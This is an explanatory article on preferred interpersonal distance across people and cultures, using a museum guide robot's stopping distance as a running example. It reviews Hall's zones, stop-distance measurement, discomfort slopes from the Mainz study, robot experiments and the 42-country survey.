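# Personalizing or Aggregating Preferences That Differ Across People and Cultures: The Case of Comfortable Distance

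## The choice of a distance for people who differ

Comfortable distance, which psychologists also call preferred interpersonal distance, is how far away a person wants another to stand in a given situation. It is a topic in proxemics, a field that the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall named in the 1960s. McCall (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Proxemics*, describes the field as the study of how people handle physical space when they interact. Comfortable distances differ from person to person, but anyone who designs something that approaches people still has to choose a distance.

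A guide robot in a museum's entrance hall might approach visitors from many countries to offer directions. Its software has to set the distance at which it stops. Eresha, Häring and colleagues treat this distance as varying with the user's cultural background in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*. But the robot cannot see a visitor's nationality, which accounts for only part of the difference between people, and it has to stop somewhere before it has any information about the person in front of it.

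### Personal space and Hall's four zones

A robot that comes too near a visitor enters the visitor's personal space, which the sociologist Leslie Hayduk defined in 1978 as the area that people "actively maintain around themselves into which others cannot intrude without arousing discomfort". Welsch, von Castell and Hecht (2019), in *The anisotropy of personal space*, call this the most prominent definition in the field. It covers only the discomfort of having others too close, but someone who wants directions is also uncomfortable when the other person stays four metres away. Welsch and colleagues proposed the term "extrusion" for standing farther away than the other person finds comfortable, as opposed to "intrusion", which means standing too close.

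Popular accounts picture personal space as a bubble that each person carries around. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, think this picture does harm. People let friends come closer than strangers and their own children closer than friends, and they want more room from the same colleague at work than at a party. Patterson et al. ask which of these passing preferences would be the real personal space. Their objection to a fixed bubble is sound, and it is why the definition of comfortable distance includes the words "in a given situation". The robot's designer needs to know only how much space a visitor wants from a stranger who offers directions in a public hall.

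The best-known figures are Hall's. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from various distances, and they measured the gap whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave eight distances. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), after watching more people in company, Hall reduced these to four zones, each with a near and a far phase.

| Zone | Hall's figures | Rounded metric equivalent | Typical use |
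|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | contact to 18 inches | 0–45 cm | comforting, love-making, wrestling |
| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet | 45–120 cm | talk about personal matters, out to arm's length |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet | 120–365 cm | impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | 12 feet and beyond | over 365 cm | speeches, important public figures |

Robot builders have adopted these zones, sometimes repeating Hall's own warning about them, as in *User Localization During Human-Robot Interaction*. Hall based the zones on observations and interviews of healthy middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them business people, professionals or intellectuals. He called the zones a first approximation and said they did not represent even Americans in general. *Interpersonal Distance in the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* adds that the zones rest on observational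 case studies alone, and that controlled experiments have consistently found a personal space with a radius of only about 1 m.

Even if the figures were exact, the robot could not use them to decide exactly where to stop, because a stranger giving directions belongs in the social zone, which is almost two and a half metres deep.

Hall also divided cultures into contact and noncontact groups, extending a distinction that the Swiss zoologist Heini Hediger had made between animal species. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior*, Hall (1963) classed Americans of mainly North European origin as noncontact because they observe many prohibitions on touching strangers and casual acquaintances. He contrasted them with Arabs, who felt shut out by Americans' low voices, limited eye contact and habit of directing their breath away. Later writers mostly use the terms to describe distance,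 with people in contact cultures preferring to stand closer together than people in noncontact cultures. Under this classification, East Asians are the extreme noncontact case, as Sicorello, Stevanov and colleagues (2019) note in *Effect of Gaze on Personal Space*.

The evidence is mixed on whether this division holds. If it did, a designer could choose distances largely by region. In *Quantitative Research in Proxemic Behavior*, an early test of Hall's impressions with 32 Arab and American students under controlled conditions, the Arabs interacted at closer range and more directly than the Americans. A screen-based experiment, *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, pointed the other way. Spanish and Italian participants stopped an approaching avatar farther away than Japanese participants did, although Hall had set southern Europeans apart from noncontact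 Americans. Neither result settles much, because the first sample was small and an avatar on a screen is a poor substitute for a stranger. McCall considers it an open question whether systematic cultural differences exist, and why they would. Hall was less certain than his followers have been. In *Proxemics* (1968), he admitted that, except in a few cases, he had never been really certain of his reading of behaviour in other cultures.

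### Five visitors and four rules

Suppose that five visitors walk into the museum and would like the robot to stop at 70, 90, 100, 120 and 170 cm.

The five distances have a mean of 110 cm and a median, or middle value, of 100 cm. The mean is higher because the visitor who wants 170 cm raises it. If that visitor wanted 270 cm, the mean would rise to 130 cm and the median would stay at 100 cm.

The standard deviation measures how far people typically lie from the mean. Here the five deviations are −40, −20, −10, +10 and +60 cm. Squaring them gives 1,600, 400, 100, 100 and 3,600, which average 1,160, and the square root of 1,160 is about 34 cm. (Researchers who estimate the spread of a whole population from a sample divide by one less than the number of people, which would give 38 cm here. With large samples the difference vanishes.)

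A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of people's preferences fall. Four of the five visitors want less than 170 cm, so 170 cm is the 80th percentile of this group. Percentiles increase in coarse steps in a group of five but smoothly in a large population, where the median is the 50th percentile.

The designer has four candidate rules.

A single distance for everybody is computed from the whole population's preferences. For the five visitors, it might be the mean or the median. A distance of 110 cm matches no visitor's preference exactly. The robot stands 40 cm too far from the first visitor and 60 cm too close to the last.

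A cautious default protects the people who need the most space, but it keeps the robot farther away than others want. If the designer chooses a high percentile of preferred distances, say 170 cm, the robot intrudes on almost no one, but a visitor who wanted it at 70 cm has to talk to it from a metre farther away.

A group default sets the distance by a person's nationality, age, sex or other group. How much it helps depends on how preferences are distributed across the groups. If the visitors who want 70, 90 and 170 cm come from one country and those who want 100 and 120 cm from another, both countries average 110 cm, and knowing a visitor's country doesn't help the robot choose a distance. If the visitors who want 70, 90 and 100 cm come from the first country and those who want 120 and 170 cm from the second, the averages are 87 and 145 cm. Knowing the country then helps, though the robot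 still stands 25 cm too close to the visitor who wants 170 cm.

Per-person adaptation sets the distance based on what each person says or does. A visitor could tell the robot to back off, or simply step back and have the robot detect it. In principle all five get the distance they want, but the robot must make its first approach before anyone has said or done anything, so one of the other rules has to set the starting distance.

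### Preference, comfort and norm

All four rules take the visitors' numbers as given, but it is not clear whether a number reflects a preference, a feeling of comfort, or a social norm. A preference is what a person would choose, all things considered, while a social norm is a shared idea of what is proper. When the three coincide, as they often do, there is no need to distinguish them.

However, the distance a person knows to be normal, the distance they find comfortable and the distance they prefer can differ. Hall reported on an anthropologist who had worked with the French for 12 years and presumably knew their norm as well as any foreigner could. He still could not bear to have them as close as they normally come in conversation, and used to barricade himself behind his desk. Hall also observed that American riders on a crowded subway accept a stranger's arm against theirs but keep their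 muscles tense. The contact is acceptable there but still uncomfortable. People may also prefer a distance that is uncomfortable. For example, a visitor who is hard of hearing may want the robot closer than feels pleasant in order to hear its directions.

An experiment can mix the three by accident. Sicorello and colleagues asked German and Japanese students to walk up to a pictured stranger and stop where the distance felt most appropriate. The German instructions used the word *angenehm* ("pleasant"), while the Japanese ones used *futsuu* ("normal" or "usual"), so the Germans may have reported comfort and the Japanese a norm. On average the Japanese stopped 24 cm farther back, but the data can't show how much of that gap, if any, comes from the wording.

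Whether the number records a norm or comfort matters in practice to the designer. A robot that departs from a norm is rude, and locals will expect visitors to adjust, while a robot that departs from a comfortable distance causes unease whatever the local manners are. Asking people which they mean may not help much. Hall held that people keep their distances largely outside awareness, so that direct questions reveal little. This is one reason to let participants walk and stop, and to measure where they end up.

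### Why distance makes a good test

The robot's problem is an example of a more general one. People disagree about food, noise, frankness and much else, and anyone who serves them all must either average their preferences or treat them differently. Most of these preferences are hard to quantify, but comfortable distance is a single number, so a designer can average it, rank people by it and state every error in centimetres. Researchers have also measured it around the world, with one survey covering 42 countries.

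People mind when a robot stands too far away as well as when it stands too close. Unlike many comforts, distance cannot safely be given in excess, so a rule that only avoids crowding can still give offence. Hall found that when Americans posted abroad backed away to a distance that suited them, the people they were talking to thought them cold and aloof.

A single distance leaves out gaze and body angle, which combine with distance to affect how intrusive someone seems. Patterson and colleagues imagine an airport lounge with rows of empty seats, where a stranger who sits six feet away, directly opposite and facing you, intrudes more than one who sits closer, two seats along in your own row. Similarly, a robot with large camera eyes could stop at the right distance and still unsettle people.

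### The running example

Five invented visitors are enough for the definitions, but comparing the four rules requires a population and a measure of harm. In the running example, these come from two separate studies.

The example uses data from a study by Sicorello and colleagues, in which 82 students (40 in Mainz, 42 in Kyoto) stopped an average of 122.8 cm from the pictured stranger, with a standard deviation of 33.9 cm. It assumes that preferred distances follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, with that mean and standard deviation. Under this assumption, about 68% of people want between 89 and 157 cm, and about 95% want between 55 and 191 cm. Hall's border between personal and social distance is 4 feet (122 cm), so it divides this population almost exactly in half.

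The estimate of harm comes from Welsch and colleagues, who had 24 Mainz students rate their discomfort at set distances from a live stranger. On a scale up to 100, discomfort rose by 1.35 points for each centimetre too close and 0.46 points for each centimetre too far. Neither team combined its results with the other's. The combination here is an illustration, and it rests on assumptions that could well be wrong.

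No real crowd is half Mainz students and half Kyoto students with an average age of 24. The students also walked towards a printed face with a black cloth below it for a body. A robot differs from both a person and a picture of one, and this robot would move towards people instead of standing still.

The normal distribution is also only an approximation. It gives about one person in 7,000 a preferred distance below zero, which is harmless. The upper end is more worrying, because students chose distances of up to 270 cm, more than four standard deviations above the mean, where a normal distribution puts fewer than one person in 100,000. Each student made eight approaches, so these may have been odd single trials. If they reflect lasting preferences, more people want a great deal of space than the example allows for, and a cautious default distance would have to be larger.

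The example is weakest where it combines the two studies. The 24 students who rated their discomfort preferred 88 cm on average, which is only about the 15th percentile of the running example's population. Their standard deviation was 17 cm, half that of the other study. The example assumes that discomfort rises at the same rate for someone who wants 160 cm as it did for these students, and at the same rate for every individual. Nobody has checked either assumption across the two samples.

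Of these weaknesses, an error in the spread matters more than an error in the mean. An error in the mean shifts the single distance and the cautious default by the same number of centimetres, so the comparison between them does not change. But if people really differ by 17 cm rather than 34, the best single distance causes only about half as much discomfort, and there is much less to gain from adapting to each person.

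## Measuring a comfortable distance and the cost of missing it

In the running example, the figures for preferred distance and discomfort per centimetre depend on how the researchers took their measurements as well as whom they measured.

### Methods and what each one captures

Most measurements of comfortable distance come from the stop-distance task, in which one person walks towards another until the participant says or shows that the distance is right. In 1971, J. L. Williams had an assistant walk up to people until they found the distance most comfortable for conversation. This is the passive version of the task, in which the participant stands still; in the active version, the participant walks.

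The two versions can give different distances. Tootell, Zapetis and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological and physiological evidence for an initial ‘Rough Sketch’ calculation*, tested 19 adults in Boston both ways. The average distance was 83 cm when a stranger approached and 67 cm when the participants walked, as reported in *Personal space increases during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Holt, Zapetis and colleagues, 2022). Tootell and colleagues suspect that people who stand still speak a little early because they see an intrusion coming and can prevent it only by speaking in time. Welsch and colleagues found no such gap, perhaps because they let participants correct the stranger's position afterwards. The students whose data the running example uses did the walking, so if the Boston gap applies to them, the example's mean is about 15 cm too low for a robot that approaches.

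Participants in a stop-distance task know that someone is measuring them. Field observers avoid this by noting or photographing people in natural settings and working out the distance between them, which was the usual behavioural method when *A Multimethod Assessment of Personal Space* appeared. Other researchers record how close a person chooses to sit to somebody else, or track both people digitally. These methods capture what people do, but an observed distance is a compromise between two people and is also affected by furniture and noise, so it doesn't reveal what either person would have chosen. The distances people keep when they are unaware of being measured also don't always correlate with the ones they choose in an announced test.

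Paper scales are the cheapest method. The participant sees a figure in the middle of a round room, imagines being that figure, and marks where somebody coming through the door should stop. *An Investigation Into Interpersonal and Peripersonal Spaces of Chinese People* (Yu, Xiong and Lee, 2020) describes the survey of 42 countries as using a paper test of this general kind. *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, which used an online version of the round room, reports that results from the test correlate with real distances at up to .52 to .76. At those correlations, the marks account for between 27% and 58% of the variation in real distances. That is good enough to identify people who want a lot of space, but not to set a robot's stopping point. Country rankings also change with the method.

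Screen tasks add the problem of converting responses into physical distance. In *From Mandate to Choice*, participants moved an avatar with a cursor, and each centimetre on the screen counted as 7.2 cm of floor. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat* used a slider on a 100 mm line between two photographs. In *The relationship between interpersonal distance preference and estimation accuracy in autism*, participants clicked to freeze a video of a stranger who covered 3.5 m in 8 to 12 seconds. At that pace, clicking half a second late shifts the result by 15 to 22 cm.

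Virtual reality can show someone approaching at life size, which a small screen can't. In the recent study *Surrogate bias*, participants held down a button to make an avatar walk towards them, and the software measured the gap from the headset to the avatar's nose. The Boston participants kept avatars only 6 to 9 cm farther away than real strangers, and those who wanted more room from real strangers mostly wanted more from avatars too (correlations of .70 and .73). Hecht, Welsch and colleagues also found similar distances for real and virtual strangers in *The shape of personal space*. Virtual reality looks like the most trustworthy of the substitutes for a live encounter, and a designer could use it to try out a robot before building it.

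### Centimetres that disagree and ranks that hold

Average distances range from about 35 cm to more than 120 cm across studies. This variation partly reflects real differences between people and situations, but it also depends on which points researchers measured between and what they asked participants for.

| Experiment | Measured between | What participants chose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tootell and colleagues | tips of the shoes | distance for talking to someone just met | 67 cm walking, 83 cm approached |
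| Yu and colleagues | chins | last point that still felt comfortable | 74 cm, from the front |
| Welsch and colleagues | middles of the feet | comfortable distance for asking directions | 88 cm |
| Hecht and colleagues | body centres | comfortable distance for asking directions | 100 cm, from the front |

The gap between the Boston and Mainz figures mostly disappears when both use the same reference points. The middle of a foot is about 13 cm behind the tip of the shoe, so measuring from the middle of both people's feet instead of the tips of their shoes would add about 25 cm. Boston's 67 cm would then be a little over 90 cm, close to the 88 cm in Mainz. A robot designer who copies a distance from a paper without checking which points it was measured between could easily be wrong by 25 cm.

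People's rank order is much steadier. Researchers measure this with a retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position on a second test and 0 if the two tests are unrelated. Hayduk reviewed many such studies in 1983 and found a correlation of about .81 for the stop-distance task. Tootell and colleagues measured another 30 people repeatedly in two sessions a few days apart, and the correlations averaged .88. Correlations are lower over longer periods. Prisoners retested after ten weeks had a correlation of .65, and people who repeated the round-room test after 16 months had correlations of .47 to .70.

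A retest correlation can be high even if the measured distances are wrong. If everybody wanted 30 cm more on the second test, the correlation would still be perfect. Tootell and colleagues found a small shift of this kind. Participants who stood still stopped the stranger about 10% farther away on the first trial than on the third. Laboratories usually average over several trials, but a museum visitor meets the robot once, so the first trial is probably the better guide.

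### Discomfort by the centimetre

A designer who knows someone's preferred distance still doesn't know how much harm missing it does. Earlier experiments had measured discomfort at only a few distances, too few to plot how it changes with distance. Welsch and colleagues set out to measure discomfort at more distances.

They recruited 24 students at the University of Mainz, 18 of them women, and asked each to imagine standing in an open space in an unfamiliar city and asking a stranger for directions. Two young women took turns as the stranger. Tape on the floor marked 15 distances, from 40 to 250 cm in steps of 15 cm. The student wore a blindfold while the stranger moved into position, then took it off, looked her in the face and rated the distance. The scale ran from −100 (maximum discomfort, too close) through 0 (ideal) to +100 (maximum discomfort, too far).

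Each student rated all 15 distances three times. The student moved between the marks in one round, and the stranger moved in the other two. In one of those two, the student answered by tilting a joystick that the stranger couldn't read, because people may hesitate to tell a stranger that she is too close. The average ratings had the same shape in all three rounds, so politeness probably didn't distort them much.

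The students also did the stop-distance task, twice walking and twice standing still. The retest correlations were .94 for walking and .85 for standing still. Each student's distance varied randomly by about 10 to 15 cm between attempts. The average stopping distance was 88.3 cm, the same as the average shortest distance that caused no discomfort. So on average the task measures the point where discomfort begins, though the two measures agreed less well for individual students, with a correlation of .55.

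To obtain the discomfort curve, Welsch and colleagues lined up each student's ratings on that student's own comfortable distance. On both sides of it a straight line fitted far better than an exponential curve. If *p* is the comfortable distance and *d* the actual one, both in centimetres, then:

- discomfort = 1.35 × (*p* − *d*) when the other person is too close
- discomfort = 0.46 × (*d* − *p*) when the other person is too far away

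The estimates are fairly precise, with 95% intervals of 1.22 to 1.48 and 0.44 to 0.48. For a visitor who wants 100 cm, a robot at 80 cm causes 27 points of discomfort and a robot at 120 cm causes 9. A robot would have to stand almost 60 cm too far away to cause as much discomfort as one 20 cm too close.

The slope for intrusion is thus almost three times the slope for extrusion. Welsch and colleagues also describe it as 1.66 times steeper, but 1.66 seems to be a difference between two slopes in standardised units. The model that figure comes from also implies a ratio of about three.

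### The valley in the average curve

Several earlier researchers believed that people tolerate small errors in distance, so that the discomfort curve is a U with a flat bottom. Welsch and colleagues saw a flat bottom at roughly 85 to 100 cm when they averaged the ratings of all 24 students, but it disappeared when they looked at each student separately. Each student's curve was closer to a V, with discomfort rising as soon as the distance moved away from the one they preferred.

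Averaging produces the valley. Suppose that three people want 80, 90 and 100 cm, and that each has exactly the V-shaped curve given above.

| Actual distance | Wants 80 cm | Wants 90 cm | Wants 100 cm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | 13.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 27.0 |
| 80 cm | 0 | 13.5 | 27.0 | 13.5 |
| 90 cm | 4.6 | 0 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 100 cm | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 110 cm | 13.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

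Between 90 and 100 cm, average comfort changes by only 1.4 points. Over the same 10 cm, the people who want 80 and 90 cm each become 4.6 points less comfortable, while the person who wants 100 cm becomes 13.5 points more comfortable. These changes nearly cancel, so a designer who saw only the averages in the last column would conclude that 10 cm hardly matters here, although it matters to all three people.

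The valley's width is therefore proportional to the spread of people's preferences, so a designer could mistake a crowd with sharply conflicting preferences for one that is easy-going about distance.

People may still have some tolerance that this experiment could not detect, because its distances were 15 cm apart. The same person's stopping distance also varies by 10 to 15 cm between attempts. A designer would gain little by controlling a robot's stopping point much more finely than that.

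### How far to trust the slopes

The sample was small and young. Both strangers were women, and the sex of the stranger can matter. Participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues let a woman come about 5 cm closer than a man. All the ratings concerned one imagined errand. The comfortable distance would be different in a crowded market or a hospital corridor, and the slopes might be too.

The curve also has to be extrapolated beyond the data. The closest mark was at 40 cm, so a student who wanted 88 cm never experienced an intrusion of more than 48 cm. In the running example, a robot that stops at 120 cm intrudes by 70 cm on someone who wants 190 cm. The formula gives that person 94.5 points, but few if any of the Mainz students experienced an intrusion that large.

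It is also unclear whether the ratings mean the same thing for different people. One student may give 100 to a distance that would only make them end the conversation, while another gives 100 only when close to panic. Both students' ratings would form a V, but the heights of the two Vs would be on different scales, and the average slope of 1.35 would mix them. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, and collecting ratings with a joystick doesn't solve it. A rule that adds up discomfort across people has to assume that their ratings are comparable, while a rule based only on preferred distances can avoid this assumption because centimetres are the same for everyone.

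### Whether standing too far away is uncomfortable at all

Tootell and colleagues dispute the outer arm of the V. They presented strangers to 19 participants at 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400% of the distance each participant had chosen. The participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "I want to move away", from 1 to 5. Agreement was highest at the closest distance, fell close to its minimum around the chosen distance, and did not rise again at two or four times that distance. Skin conductance, which increases with arousal, followed much the same pattern. A power law, in which discomfort is proportional to distance raised to a negative power, fitted the average ratings better than an exponential or logarithmic curve.

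The curve-fitting is weak evidence against a V because all three curves that Tootell and colleagues compared fall steadily with distance. Only two of the five distances were shorter than the preferred one, too few to distinguish a straight line from a bend. The flat ratings at long range are stronger evidence. But the other two statements were about one person making the other uncomfortable, and someone who needs directions from a stranger three metres away has no reason to agree with any of the three statements. Welsch and colleagues asked directly whether the distance was too far, and they gave their students a reason to talk.

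Some older evidence suggests that people feel worse both when they stand too close and when they stand too far apart. In *Affective reactions to interpersonal distances by friends and strangers*, Ashton, Shaw and Worsham (1980) placed man-woman pairs at six distances. Strangers felt better as the gap narrowed to a certain point and worse as it narrowed further, while friends felt better the closer they stood.

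The results from Boston and Mainz are compatible if the outer arm exists only for people who want something from each other. Welsch and colleagues write that discomfort at long range presupposes a wish to interact, and Tootell and colleagues allow that task instructions may explain the disagreement. The visitors in the running example are lost and want directions, so they mind a robot that stays three metres away. For a visitor who is looking at a painting and doesn't mind that distance, the slope of 0.46 should probably be zero.

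### From people to robots

Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) point out in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* that the zones Hall described for people differ from those for robots. Even the direction of the difference is hard to predict. Participants in the experiment by Hecht and colleagues stayed 1.24 m from a mannequin on a tripod, 24 cm farther than from a person. But in an earlier virtual-reality experiment that Hecht and colleagues describe, participants kept about the same distance from a robot avatar as from a male avatar.

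Studies with real robots have also had mixed results. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 cm tall, for three minutes at each of four distances. Average comfort was 8.3 out of 10 at 2 m and 7.6 at half a metre. The human discomfort curve instead predicts about 51 points of discomfort at either distance for someone who prefers 88 cm.

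People may still care about a robot's distance even though the average rating stayed flat. The distances always came in order from far to near, so growing familiarity with the robot may have offset the effect of its being closer. Ameca also stood still throughout, and a robot that cannot walk up to anyone is presumably less threatening. Individual ratings at half a metre ranged from 2.8 to 9.8, so the average may again hide disagreement between people.

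A robot's arm position can change how close people let it come. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a humanoid 1.18 m tall approached 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it when any closer would be uncomfortable. With its arms down, they stopped it at 62 cm in a narrow room and 66 cm in a wider one, measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair. With its arms stretched forward, they stopped it at about 98 cm in both rooms. To satisfy 80% of the participants, the robot had to stop at 88 cm with its arms down and at 147 cm with its arms forward.

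The robot's outstretched arms reached 45 cm in front of its chest, but people moved their limit back by only 31 to 36 cm, so its hands ended up closer to them than its chest had been with the arms down. Gao and colleagues warn that their measure mixes the robot's shape with people's reaction to it, and the shape alone could account for the whole increase.

The same experiment shows that the stop-distance task can miss a loss of comfort. Gao and colleagues detected no effect of the room's width on where people stopped the robot, but comfort ratings were slightly lower in the narrow room, and 36 of the 41 participants said that the robot's closeness constrained them more there.

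Speed also matters. Jafari and colleagues had 32 people walk down a hallway past a wheeled robot moving at either 1.4 or 2.8 m per second. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher one. Comfort correlated slightly more strongly with the time until the person and robot would collide if both kept going than with the smallest distance between them (.27 against .22 on a scale from 0 to 1). But when Jafari and colleagues used each measure to make a yes-or-no prediction of comfort, distance did better. Even the lower speed is a brisk walk, faster than a guide robot needs to approach anyone.

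Even for distances between people, the evidence conflicts on whether direction matters. Hecht and colleagues found a roughly circular personal space, while participants in the experiment by Yu and colleagues stopped a stranger 74 cm away in front but let the same stranger come within 44 cm from directly behind. Gao and colleagues tested only frontal approaches. Until someone tests other directions, a guide robot is safer approaching from where the visitor can see it.

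Human distances can serve as a first guess for a robot, but the designer can easily replace them by running a stop-distance task with the robot itself, moving at its working speed and with its arms positioned as they will be in use. The slopes are harder to replace, because none of these robot experiments measured how much discomfort rises per centimetre on both sides of each person's preferred distance. The running example therefore uses the human slopes.

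## How much people differ by country, person, situation and year

The running example assumes that preferred distances have a standard deviation of about 34 cm. In the studies that allow a calculation, nationality accounts for only about 10 to 14% of the variation in how far people stay from a stranger, and most of the rest lies between people of the same nationality. A robot given a visitor's nationality would therefore still lack most of the information it needed. The distance a person wants also depends on who is approaching, and people's preferences changed within a few years during the COVID-19 pandemic.

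### Forty-two countries on one paper scale

*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017), the 42-country survey mentioned earlier, gives the widest view of national differences. The researchers questioned 8,943 people in 2013. To reach ordinary residents rather than students, they recruited through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls. Each participant saw a line marked from 0 to 220 cm with a human figure at either end, imagined being one of the figures, and marked how close the other could come while they could still talk comfortably. Participants did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person. The marks record the nearest comfortable point, so someone who accepts a stranger at 90 cm might still prefer 110 cm.

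National averages for comfortable distance from a stranger ranged from about 79 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). The next shortest distances were in Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria, and the next longest were in Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda.

Other accounts of the survey give figures that differ by a few centimetres. The survey article shows the national averages only in a chart, so Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020) measured the chart in pixels to get numbers for *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*.

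Sorokowska and colleagues also report overall averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons, but these figures look like a mistake. The average for strangers can hardly be 135 cm if the highest country average is 140 cm and the United States, 13th from the bottom, averages about 89 cm. The same three numbers appear in the article's statistical models as intercepts, which are the distances predicted when every other variable, including age, equals zero. A designer who used 135 cm as a world average would place a robot farther away than people in almost every country preferred.

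The ranking fits Hall's division of cultures into contact and noncontact poorly. Argentina and Peru have short distances, as he would have expected. But Saudi Arabia has the third-longest distance, although Hall described Arabs as standing close, and Austria has one of the shortest. The United States and Germany rank next to each other, and Schott (2020) points out that Britons want about as much room as Brazilians.

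Hall's grouping fits preferred distances no better within Europe. *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic* (Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues, 2021) used the European part of the same data. The Portuguese and Croatians, like the Norwegians and Estonians, wanted about a metre or more from strangers, while Greeks, Russians and Poles preferred to be closer. Hall's grouping may still describe how much people touch each other, which the survey did not measure.

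Individual countries' positions in the ranking are also uncertain. Romania's average comes from 56 people, 48 of them women. If Romanians differ among themselves about as much as people elsewhere, chance could have moved that average by 10 cm in either direction. The samples from Croatia and Iran had more than 600 people each, so their averages are much more precise. Sorokowska and colleagues add that nobody has tested how well samples like theirs represent people worldwide.

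They also caution that they measured stated preferences and that real choices may differ. Gokmen and colleagues compared the national averages with the early spread of COVID-19 in 40 countries, up to 7 April 2020, and found slower growth where people preferred longer distances. This is mildly encouraging, since it would make sense if the answers reflected how far apart people actually stand. But the analysis did not account for differences between countries in testing, government measures and much else that affects an epidemic.

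### Strangers, acquaintances and close persons

How much room someone wants depends heavily on who is approaching. *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that Romanians let someone they are close to come within about 50 cm, but keep strangers about 140 cm away. That 90 cm difference is larger than the 60 cm between the highest and lowest national averages for strangers.

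People in some countries distinguish much less between loved ones and strangers. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* reports that Hungarians kept even loved ones at least 75 cm away. That is nearly as far as Argentinians keep from strangers. Norwegians want about a metre from strangers but let a close person come to about 40 cm.

The order of countries changes with the relationship. Sorokowska and colleagues report that countries' distances for strangers and acquaintances correlate at .69, and those for acquaintances and close persons at .70. The correlation between strangers and close persons was only .38. They conclude that a country's distance from strangers predicts its distance from close persons less well than it predicts its distance from acquaintances.

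The last correlation, .38, is hard to interpret because Sorokowska and colleagues do not say whether they calculated it across countries or across individuals. *Recommended distances for physical distancing during COVID-19 pandemics reveal cultural connections* (Chai, El Mossadeq and colleagues, 2023) used the national averages from the survey's supplement and found correlations above .6 for all three pairs of relationships. If both calculations are right, the .38 probably describes individuals. National averages for different relationships would then be fairly strongly correlated, but a person's distance from strangers would only weakly predict that person's distance from friends.

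The questionnaire's design may have distorted these figures. Everyone answered the three questions together, so one answer could have influenced the next. Sorokowska and colleagues also suspect that the phrase "a close relationship" brings a short distance to mind.

Temperature was the only national characteristic that predicted distance. For each degree of higher average annual temperature, people let strangers come 0.82 cm closer but kept close persons 1.27 cm farther away. Temperature had no detectable effect on the distance people kept from acquaintances. Wealth and life expectancy (combined in the Human Development Index), population growth, loyalty to one's own group and the burden of infectious disease predicted none of the three distances.

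Sorokowska and colleagues offer several explanations for the reversal. Warmth may make people feel friendlier towards strangers, people in cold places may huddle with those they love, and a higher risk of infection in hot places may discourage close contact. The researchers did not test the first two ideas, and their data give the third little support, since the burden of infectious disease had no direct effect on any of the distances.

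The effect is statistically strong for close persons but weaker for strangers (p = .015), and a p-value that low is not very surprising in an analysis that tested eight predictors on three distances. Chai and colleagues call the link with strangers hypothesised but unconfirmed. The link is also of little use for predicting how much distance people in a particular country want from strangers. People in Uganda and Saudi Arabia, which are hot, want a lot, while people in Austria and Ukraine, which are much cooler, want little.

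Age and sex mattered even less. Women wanted to stand 3.7 cm farther from strangers than men did and 2.7 cm farther from acquaintances, with no difference for close persons. Each year of age added 0.08 cm for acquaintances and close persons, so a 70-year-old would want only 4 cm more than a 20-year-old. Age had no detectable effect for strangers.

Studies disagree about whether women or men stand closer to others. Sorokowska and colleagues predicted that women would, as most earlier studies suggested, but their results did not bear this out. This may be because they did not tell participants whether the approaching person was a man or a woman. That can matter, since women in the experiment by Sicorello and colleagues stopped closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The sex difference also varies by country, and was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, among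 others. *Perceived Interpersonal Distances* (Chen, Lee and Rahman, 2023), a later experiment in Taiwan, found that local women kept more distance than local men, but found no clear sex difference among students from Southeast Asia.

### How often two people reverse the national order

National averages can differ while individual preferences largely overlap. In the experiment that supplied the running example's mean and spread, Japanese students stopped an average of 134.6 cm from the pictured stranger, with a standard deviation of 32.6 cm. German students stopped an average of 110.5 cm away, with a standard deviation of 28.7 cm.

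Suppose we pick one German and one Japanese student at random. If distances in both groups are normally distributed, so is the Japanese student's distance minus the German student's. The mean of this difference is 134.6 − 110.5 = 24.1 cm. The two groups' variances add, so its standard deviation is √(32.6² + 28.7²) = 43.4 cm. The German student wants more space when the difference is below zero, which is 24.1 / 43.4 = 0.56 standard deviations below the mean. About 29% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so always assuming that the Japanese student wants more space would be wrong about 29% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

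Sicorello and colleagues found that nationality explained about 14% of the variation in distance, after excluding variation due to the other factors in the experiment. The remaining 86% was between students of the same nationality. Some of this is chance, because people do not stop at exactly the same place twice, but the high retest correlations suggest that most of it reflects lasting differences between people.

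Students from the same country also differ widely in the distance they prefer. The standard deviation is 28.7 cm among Germans and 32.6 cm among Japanese, compared with 33.9 cm for everyone together, so knowing a student's nationality only slightly reduces the uncertainty about their preferred distance.

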